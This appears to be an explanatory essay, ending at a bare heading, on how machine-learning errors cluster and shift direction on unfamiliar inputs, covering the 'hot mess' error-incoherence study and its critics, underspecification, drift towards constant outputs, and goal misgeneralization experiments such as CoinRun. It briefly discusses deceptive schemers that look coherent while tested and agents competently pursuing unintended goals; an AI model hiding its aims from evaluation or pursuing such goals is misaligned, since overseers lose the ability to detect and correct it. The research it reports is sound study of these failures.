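An agent may need to get every part of a task right. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. In one example, another agent reports that a software update succeeded, but a live dashboard shows that the new version is failing. The model has to notice the conflict, trust the dashboard and undo the update. The tasks have between five and six required checks on average, and a model passes a task only if it satisfies all of them.

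GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, satisfied 66.7% of the checks and passed 28.7% of the tasks. If its check failures had been independent, it would have passed only 13.8% of the tasks. Its failures therefore clustered in some tasks, and more of the others had none.

Failures may bunch together because one causes the next, but they can also bunch together because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, each with five checks. It satisfies each check independently, with probability 0.90 on easy tasks and 0.43 on hard ones, so it satisfies 66.5% of checks overall. Someone who assumed all tasks were alike would expect it to satisfy all five checks on 0.665⁵, or 13%, of tasks. It actually does so on 59% of easy tasks and 1.5% of hard ones, or about 30% overall.

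Lai and colleagues tested for direct links between failures by measuring co-failure lift, which is the chance that a check fails after another check in the same task has failed, divided by the chance expected if failures were independent. A lift of 1 means no link. For GPT-6 Astra, the lift was 1.47 over all tasks, but 0.96 on medium-length tasks and 1.01 on long ones. On short tasks it was 1.42, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Differences in difficulty may therefore explain part of the gap between 28.7% and 13.8%. For 11 of the 15 models, the lift on short tasks was significantly above 1. Lai and colleagues interpret this as early mistakes causing later ones, but it could also arise because some short tasks are harder than others.

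If the failures bunch because certain tasks are hard, a distribution shift toward those tasks will cause more failures in deployment. If they bunch because a random slip early in any task spoils the rest, changing the mix of tasks makes less difference, and the problem is how one error leads to others.

Failures also clustered by kind of action. The models failed between 58% and 72% of checks on closing actions, such as releasing a shared file or handing work to another agent, and between 83% and 97% of checks on keeping to time windows. Even GPT-6 Astra, which failed a third of checks overall, failed more than 58% of checks on closing actions. A deployment with many handovers could therefore go much worse than the model's average score suggests.

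### Between repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts the same task. From their division of error into squared bias and variance, they define

Error-incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

A model's score is its total variance over a set of questions divided by its total error on them. A score of 0 means the model's behaviour never varies, so any error is the same each time, and a score of 1 means all of the error comes from variation between attempts.

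For multiple-choice questions, their main version of the formula uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Let y put all the probability on the correct option, let f be the model's probabilities in one attempt, and let f̄ be a normalized geometric average of f over all attempts. Then

Average cross-entropy error = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(y‖f̄) replaces squared bias, and the average of KL(f̄‖f) is the variance. Versions based on squared error and on right-or-wrong scoring gave similar results.

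A model can have a high error-incoherence score even when all its failures are the same. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 20%. If each answer is a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, the squared bias is 0.08 and the variance is 0.32, so error-incoherence is 80%. If the wrong answer is harmful, every failure does the same harm, and the failures do not cancel unless someone combines several attempts.

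The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. They used tasks including GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about risky tendencies such as a desire for self-preservation. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured how much this pattern varied between attempts.

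Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or its number of actions. They also compared attempts at the same question, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. Attempts longer than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. Setting a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

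Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. As models grew, bias shrank at similar rates on questions of all difficulties, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer's job was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function

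f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the location of the minimum and A sets the shape of the bowl, which was 50 times more steeply curved in some directions than in others. Hägele and colleagues generated many paths to the minimum with a hand-written program that took steps of fixed length. They wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits and trained the transformers to predict the next step. In testing, each transformer had to follow its own predictions from a new starting point.

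Error-incoherence rose along the path for models of every size. Larger transformers ended closer to the minimum, but they reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to follow a steady path to it. The experiment was unusually controlled because the researchers knew the exact goal. But the test paths used the same kind of function as the training paths, so the result gives little reason to expect that a model would still have the right target after a large shift.

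### Objections to the "hot mess" results

The paper more broadly claims that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the researchers measure a narrow statistical quantity but draw conclusions from the everyday meaning of "incoherent". By their measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior author of the paper, agreed about the broken model and apologized for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post. Another author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence".

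RobertM also argued that the paper emphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in a summary figure. Those two are the toy optimizer and a survey in which separate groups of people ranked animals, organizations, people and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. The third, which uses actual language models, gives the mixed result for Qwen3. RobertM's criticism of the emphasis is therefore fair, and the revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

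RobertM argued that the smaller toy optimizers had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal, and that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends measured in toy systems have often extended to large models, and that such measurements predict better than thought experiments.

They disagreed most directly over what low bias implies. RobertM gave the example of a model whose error is nearly all variance. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably differ between copies and over time. RobertM also complained that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer easily fits the framework as a case of high bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome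 its designers do not want. RobertM told another commenter that schemers look friendly, and "incoherent" in the paper's sense, while researchers are measuring them. Both points can be correct. A schemer would have a high bias on the inputs where it acts on its aims, but a test without such inputs would not detect it. A test can miss model C's bias in the same way, even though model C has no hidden aims.

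Other critics questioned the link between variance and incompetence. A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the best strategy in many games is deliberately random, so a skilled player can have high variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* challenges the finding on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

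Even if all these objections failed, the study would not show how errors behave under distribution shift. Hägele and colleagues keep the model and the task fixed and vary the random sampling of answers. On GPQA and MMLU they also vary the worked examples in the prompt, but the question stays the same. They compare easy questions with hard ones but do not isolate a change from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. They also note that their method needs a clear correct answer or target, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals.

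### Why one kind of randomness does not imply another

Model C can fully satisfy Jordan's definition of independent errors even though its errors are completely clustered. Suppose every training run produces a model that fails on the same rare kind of request and on nothing else. For any given request, err_i is then the same in every run. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so the errors are independent between runs.

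Jordan's real networks show a milder version of this. If every test image had the same 5.6% chance of causing an error, the variance of test accuracy would be about 2.5 times what Jordan observed. The observed variance is smaller because the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of ε_i across images, where p is the overall error rate. The predicted spread of 0.145 points implies that the error rates of single images have a standard deviation of about 18 points around their average of 5.6%. Nearly every network gets most images right, but there are some images that most networks get wrong. A shift towards the images with high error rates would lower the accuracy of almost any network that this training method produces, whatever its seed.

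Independence between repeated answers has a similar limit. Ali found no detectable pattern across questions when a single model's answers came from independent draws. This is expected, because each draw uses the random number generator separately. It doesn't show whether the chance of error is 1% on one kind of question and 99% on another. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they were about. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Some errors were inevitable without the passages, but a model that was guessing would have spread its answers over the options.

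Ali found patterns in the errors when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or a set of examples in the prompt. Many products place the same instructions before every user's request, which could similarly link errors across users.

The number of different inputs matters too. Jordan's networks have almost equal accuracy because good luck on some images offsets bad luck on others, which requires many different images. Suppose deployment involves m equally common images, and each training run has an independent 40% chance of getting each one wrong. The standard deviation of a network's error rate is then √(0.24/m). This is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, about 5 points with 100, and 49 points with a single image, because the network is then either always right or always wrong. A shift that narrows the range of inputs can therefore make a network's error rate depend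 heavily on the luck of its training run again, even if the shift does not favour difficult inputs.

The variation between training runs is close to unpredictable. Jordan found that if one starting weight was multiplied by 1.001, the network's predictions after 128 passes over the data differed from the original network's on 5.14% of test images. The predictions of two networks with entirely different seeds differed on 5.19%.

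Once training is over, however, the outcome is fixed, and developers usually deploy many copies of the trained model. If 1,000 hospitals each trained their own classifier, and each had an independent 40% chance of misreading a certain kind of scan, about 400 of them would misread it. If all 1,000 used copies of one classifier, there would be a 40% chance that every hospital misread it and a 60% chance that none did. The expected number of hospitals with the error is 400 in both cases, but with copies, a second opinion from another hospital would repeat the mistake.

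## What sets the direction of errors on unfamiliar inputs

Training data do not determine what a model does with unfamiliar inputs. Training lowers the model's average loss, which measures its error on the training examples:

Training loss = (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for training input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct output, and L is the penalty for any difference. The formula includes only training inputs, so two models that agree on all of them have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Held-out examples from the training distribution rarely distinguish the models either, because they are the same kinds of input.

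*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in nature. A model can label them correctly from the shape of the object or from the background, and only an unusual photograph, such as a bird in a street, reveals which it uses. Colour or texture can be a better guide than shape for traffic signs and medical images.

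Such a task is underspecified. To measure how underspecified it is, Teney and colleagues take the largest set of models that all do well in training and validation but nearly always disagree on shifted inputs. They divide the volume of this set by the volume of all the models the architecture can represent.

### Architecture, pretraining and available features

When several models fit the training data, something other than fit must determine which one the learner ends up with. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image were the same. In one training set, the objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so a network could succeed by comparing any one of these properties.

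A vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of an image directly, learned to compare colours. It was 92.9% accurate on new coloured objects, but only 66.2% on objects without colour and 62.6% on plain grey silhouettes. The researchers then made pairs that matched in some properties but not others. The table gives the median share of these pairs that the transformer labelled "same" over five training runs. The right answer is "same" only in the last row.

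| What the two objects share | From scratch, trained on coloured shapes | Pretrained, then trained on coloured shapes | Pretrained, then trained on grey silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% | 2% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 24% |
| Colour, texture and shape | 97% | 100% | 100% |

CLIP pretraining, which matched 400 million images to their captions, removed most of the errors on pairs that shared only colour, but not those on pairs that shared both colour and texture. Training on silhouettes also removed nearly all of the errors on pairs that shared both. Architecture also mattered. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from scratch, it showed no preference for colour or texture.

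### Defects that every run shares

Sometimes the best possible model for the training distribution has to use a misleading feature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Doctors can base that judgment on information that is not in the image, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse in training.

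Every well-trained run should therefore learn to use the ink. In practice the network would be used on lesions before any doctor had marked them, so its errors would tend to be missed cancers. A vote among several runs would not correct this. Training data from clinics that do not mark lesions could help, since ink would then predict the diagnosis less well.

Training runs can also share a defect without such a conflict. Tartaglini and colleagues' transformer could have done equally well on its training data by comparing either shapes or colours, but its architecture and training procedure usually led it to compare colours.

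### Defects that differ between runs

D'Amour and colleagues mainly study cases where the choice depends on chance. In one case study, they trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, using different seeds and ways of setting the initial weights. They tested both groups on artificially corrupted images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

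| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Runs with almost equal ImageNet scores could differ by several points on pixelated images. A run's ImageNet score was a poor guide to its score on corrupted images, and doing well on one type of corruption did not reliably mean doing well on another. The spread in ImageNet scores between runs was about what random errors would produce, in line with Jordan's finding that errors are nearly independent in familiar conditions. The spread on ObjectNet was larger than random errors would produce.

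Seeds affect which mistakes a classifier makes, but a large part of the pattern is the same in every run. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation between runs. Two ResNet-50 runs gave the same answer on about 49% of ObjectNet images. Both can have been right on at most 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. The same calculation for BiT also gives at least 23% of images, nearly half of its errors.

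Another case study by D'Amour and colleagues gives clearer evidence that single training runs have their own systematic defects. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. For two of the models, they compared the predicted probability of disease with its actual frequency. The two models' results were nearly identical on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. On that fifth type, a predicted risk of 30% could therefore correspond to a different actual frequency of disease for each model, and no test on the familiar cameras would have revealed this.

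In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected estimates of the variation between runs for seven medical imaging tasks. The standard deviations were between 0.002 and 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test sets had only 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation on larger test sets, although the variation may still be greater for particular groups of patients.

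Some seeds can also produce a much worse model than others. Tartaglini and colleagues' best model, a CLIP transformer trained on line drawings of random closed curves, was nearly perfect on three unfamiliar kinds of object in four of five runs but did much worse in the fifth. If most runs are sound, a vote among them can outweigh a bad one, but developers who train a single model get whichever defect its seed produces.

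### Drift towards a constant

A network's outputs may also move towards one fixed answer as its inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this answer is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. They call it the optimal constant solution:

f* = the constant f that minimizes (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

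For an ordinary classifier, f* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For a network that predicts a number and minimizes squared error, f* is the average label.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens inside the layers. A layer multiplies the features it receives, φ(x), by a matrix of weights, W, and adds a bias term, b, which is a learned constant:

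Wφ(x) + b

1. After training, W responds strongly to only a few combinations of features, which are the ones that training inputs tend to produce.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these combinations, so Wφ(x) is smaller than usual.
3. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further.
4. Near the output, the bias terms outweigh what remains of the signal. They are the same for every input, so the output is nearly the same too.

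This explains why the output becomes constant, but not why the constant is a good guess. To examine that, the researchers calculated what their trained networks would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to f*. They also proved, for a simplified network, that the final bias term depends only on the training examples nearest the decision boundary. This term matches f* if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

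Suppose 90% of the scans in a training set are healthy. The bias term then adds ln(9), or about 2.2, to the log-odds of "healthy". On a familiar scan of a sick patient, the features contribute −6, so the log-odds are −3.8 and the probability of "healthy" is 2%. A new scanner produces images whose features are a tenth as strong, so they contribute only −0.6. The log-odds become 1.6, and the probability of "healthy" rises to 83%. The classifier now misses the disease in this patient and will miss it in most sick patients scanned on that machine. Other training runs would probably err in the same direction, because they learned from the same labels. If the two classes were equally common in training, the bias term would favour neither.

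Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces, and product reviews. They measured the size of each shift by how easily a simple classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The larger the shift, the closer the networks' outputs were to f*. This held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong even without a shift.

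One exception was images that an attacker had altered to fool the network, which produced stronger features than normal and moved the outputs away from f*. The outputs also moved away from f* when the researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces and asked a network to estimate each person's age. The estimates rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. These errors are directional in the strict sense, since averaging the estimates over many noisy photographs would still give too high an age. Blurring the same photographs moved the outputs towards f*, so the type of corruption mattered as well as its severity.

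A network with few inputs and an unbounded output may instead extend the last straight segment of the function it has learned, so its predictions grow without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both results are correct in their own settings. A classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit, and many large networks contain normalization layers that keep signals within bounds. The paper describes the constant as more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurdly large one.

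Developers can use the drift to make a model cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The constant solution is therefore to abstain, and the networks did abstain more often as the shift grew. An ordinary classifier, whose training gave no incentive to abstain, almost never did. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The drift has known exceptions, so this method does not guarantee caution.

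### Answers that name the style of a picture

In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues examined which wrong answers a classifier gives after a shift. They tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on six styles of picture. It misclassified 40% of ordinary photographs, 65% of paintings, 76% of clip art, 82% of sketches and 90% of infographics, compared with 24% of ImageNet's own test images.

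Many of the errors reflected the style of the picture rather than the object in it. The classifier tended to label clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". Rusak and colleagues found no such pattern on the ordinary photographs, even though the error rate there had also risen by 16 points. A shift can therefore concentrate errors without giving them an obvious direction.

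The "envelope" errors may be compatible with a drift towards a constant, which Kang and colleagues also saw on sketches. They measured all of a classifier's probabilities, while Rusak and colleagues looked only at its top answer. If the training classes are about equally common, the constant gives none of them a clear lead, so a weak signal, such as thin lines on a white background, could be enough to put "envelope" first. Neither paper tests this explanation. Rusak and colleagues also analysed the errors of only one classifier, so other runs might produce different labels.

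### The same patterns in language models

Language models also learn misleading features. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia. They wrote each type of fact in its own grammatical pattern, so facts about countries, for example, had a different sentence structure from facts about genres. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but 40% in the pattern of another subject. The smaller models fell from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%.

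When Shaib and colleagues kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. A comparable error would be answering "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" The experiment shows that a larger model can be just as prone to such shortcuts, but not how common they are, because the researchers deliberately built the correlation between pattern and answer into the data.

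Language models, at least small ones, also differ between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they varied substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that models with the same accuracy on familiar sentences could follow different rules on new ones. Some runs settled on a rule based on grammatical structure, some settled on one based on word order, and others switched back and forth throughout training.

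Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that handled the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. One-layer transformers all failed, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths used in training. The architecture gave every one-layer run the same defect, and the outcome depended on the seed only in deeper networks.

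Zhao and colleagues also reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 language models and retrained each 80 times on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some of the smaller model's runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Every run of the larger model reached that level, but its runs split in the same way when the share of questions was lower. More parameters reduced the amount of data needed for consistent results, but the outcome could still depend on the random seed.

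Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that on ordinary text, the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, which never happened with smaller models. The agreement was less reliable for rare words, which are more like the inputs that a shift makes common.

The drift towards a constant takes a different form in language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. Both included unfamiliar questions, which require knowledge the model did not acquire in pretraining. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions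 were half B and half C, while those to the familiar questions stayed even. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

In the image experiments, the constant reflected the whole training set, but here it reflected only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data. A test with trivia questions supports this. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar, while a model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to random questions did not. Similarly, reward models whose unfamiliar training answers were all correct came to rate unfamiliar answers as correct whether they were or not. So a trained evaluator can also err in a consistent direction on unfamiliar inputs.

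### Agreement between models, and whether it does harm

Recent work on language models differs most from the older image results on how much models have in common. D'Amour and colleagues stressed that identical training can produce different behaviour. The language-model studies, including *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and the study by Kim and colleagues, more often find that models with different training make the same mistakes. These findings do not directly contradict the image results, because they come from comparing finished models on standard questions, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared runs of one method on shifted inputs. Developers rarely train a large language model many times, so there is little evidence on how much its behaviour after a shift depends on the random seed.

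Models can agree on one answer even when others are also correct. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six language models logic puzzles with between two and six correct solutions. Each model gave one solution far more often than chance would predict. On one set of puzzles, any two models had the same most frequent solution in 63% to 91% of cases, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen at random. On another set, the range was 66% to 95%.

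The models could still find the other solutions. On the first set, when Hou and Tang added clues that left only a rarely chosen solution, the three models they studied most closely found it at least 95% of the time. The favourite was often the solution that a simple search would reach first if it started with the item that had the fewest options. When the prompt listed the options in reverse order, between 42% and 49% of these models' answers moved to the solution that the search now reached first. The wording of the prompt largely set the direction of the models' preference, which did no harm because every solution was correct.

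The same consistency is harmful when only one reading of a request is right. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. On one benchmark of short Python problems, each model wrote ten programs per task, and all ten behaved indistinguishably on 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. The models often chose the wrong interpretation. A developer who looked for disagreement among those ten matching programs would have found none, and so had no warning that the description was incomplete.

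## Incompetent failures and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A classifier that labels sketches "envelope" errs consistently, but it has lost its skill at recognizing objects. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such a loss of skill a benign failure. He used "malign" for failures in which a model stays skilled on unfamiliar inputs but uses the skill for something its designers did not want. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) connects malign failures with what researchers now call goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal on new inputs.

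Christiano accepted that benign failures could be catastrophic where the stakes are high, as human incompetence can be, and compared them to security holes, which give an attacker an opening. But benign failures do not systematically work against people, whereas in a malign failure the system uses its abilities to pursue some other goal at people's expense. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely, and that developers might be able to prevent them even in the worst case. He did not think eliminating all benign failures was possible or necessary.

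Errors can lean in one direction without being malign. The skin-lesion network that relied on doctors' ink marks would tend to miss cancers, but it would not be pursuing missed cancers in any useful sense. An agent with the wrong goal, unlike the network, can find ways around obstacles.

Christiano conceded that the boundary is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person prefers, then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may find a strategy that satisfies it but badly violates the person's real preferences. The original mistake is ordinary incompetence, but the result systematically works against the person, much as optimization exploits evaluator bias. Christiano hoped the boundary would be sharper for systems designed to accept correction rather than to find optimal behaviour, but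 he called this highly speculative.

### Where the skill comes from

Christiano also argued that a malign failure must reuse computation that the model already performs in training. A network becomes skilled only because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes its weights to improve its results on the training data. Training therefore cannot have given skill to a part of the network that is never, or almost never, active on those data. Skilled misbehaviour on a new input must come from parts that are also active in training, where conditions happen to lead them to good results.

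A commenter thought the argument assumed that AI systems do not generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he did not intend this. He claimed only that the skilled parts of a model must do something on the training data, and they may well keep working elsewhere. The commenter explained that they had read the original wording to mean that a model cannot behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs.

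If Christiano is right, people who inspect a network's internal workings could look for the sources of malign failures in its activity on training data, without imagining every possible input. The argument is weaker for very large training sets, though. A kind of input that makes up only one in 1,000 examples would still appear a million times in a set of a billion, which may be enough to train a separate skill.

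### The coin experiment

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. In their best-known experiment, the agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it started at the left of a level, avoided enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward for reaching a coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right.

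For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward on every training level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin on 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The researchers suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. On one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

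Some of these researchers worked for a company whose training method the paper promotes, but an independent replication supports their interpretation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that the agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. An agent trying to reach coins should have done much worse.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place on 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels. As the share rose, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. Moving the coin in even 2% of levels cut this failure to about a third of its original rate, although the agents died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every training level, and this mild variety was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

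### Other goals that agents learned

The table gives further examples. The first three come from Koch and colleagues and the other two from Shah and colleagues.

| Task in training | Change in testing | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese in a maze, always in the top right corner | Cheese in random places | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow gem in a maze | A yellow star and a red gem | Almost always went to the yellow star |
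| Open chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters for 25 steps, with shields for protection | 200 steps, by which time the monsters are often gone | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Evaluate expressions with two unknowns, after asking the user for their values | No unknowns | Asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" |

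The model in the last example was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and its "training" consisted of ten worked examples in the prompt. It generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns and failed only in the case where it should not have asked anything.

The gem experiment has no right answer until someone specifies whether colour or shape matters. The rewards fitted both, so the agent's choice of colour reflected its inductive biases. In the monster game, the agent did have some evidence against preferring shields, since it earned rewards for apples and never for shields. But monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that overvalued shields still did well. The shift came from letting the game run longer, and agents trained for 100 steps did not have the problem.

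### The misleading guide

In the coin experiment, the misdirected agent still did fairly well, since running right often leads to the coin. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which a skilled agent did far worse than a random one. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It receives a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the correct order was often present, though it sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

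The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and kept collecting penalties. It could have noticed the penalties, because its observations included its past rewards. Ideally, it would have abandoned the partner after a penalty and explored on its own. In training, however, following the partner had always been a good way to find the right order.

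The same agent also failed incompetently. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually earn a total reward of 0 or 1, so getting stuck did little damage, whereas skilfully following the wrong guide produced a large negative total. Another team had built this agent to study imitation, so it was not designed to fail. But the researchers deliberately used a misleading guide to test it, so the result is little evidence of how often an agent would meet such a guide in use.

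### How rare the deciding cases can be

Correct rewards may not be enough if the cases that separate the right goal from the wrong one are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this. Suppose the rewards are scaled so that an agent's total is always between 0 and 1, and a substitute goal leads to the same behaviour as the true goal on most training levels. On the remaining levels, which they call distinguishing, an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute can score more than C below the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, there is an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute with

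Loss in training ≤ α

Loss in deployment > β × C

Real training stops when an agent is close to optimal, say within ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. For example, if α is 0.1%, β is 90% and C is 0.8, the agent loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. The arithmetic is the same as for model C, with distinguishing levels 900 times as common in deployment as in training. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on the learner's inductive biases.

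To see when agents learn a substitute goal, the researchers trained them by ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the intended and substitute goals require different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%. In a game where the cheese was usually in one corner, and in a version of the keys and chests game, agents pursued the substitute goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing ones. In a game where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough to teach them to go to the cheese, and longer training helped slightly. Below these thresholds, the agents still scored highly by the substitute goal, so their failures were not simply due to incompetence.

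These thresholds come from small games, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for large models. But the experiments show that a learner can receive correct feedback on the distinguishing levels and still not learn from it. The reward was always correct on those levels, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that designers may specify rewards wrongly in just such unusual cases.

### Better planning towards the wrong goal

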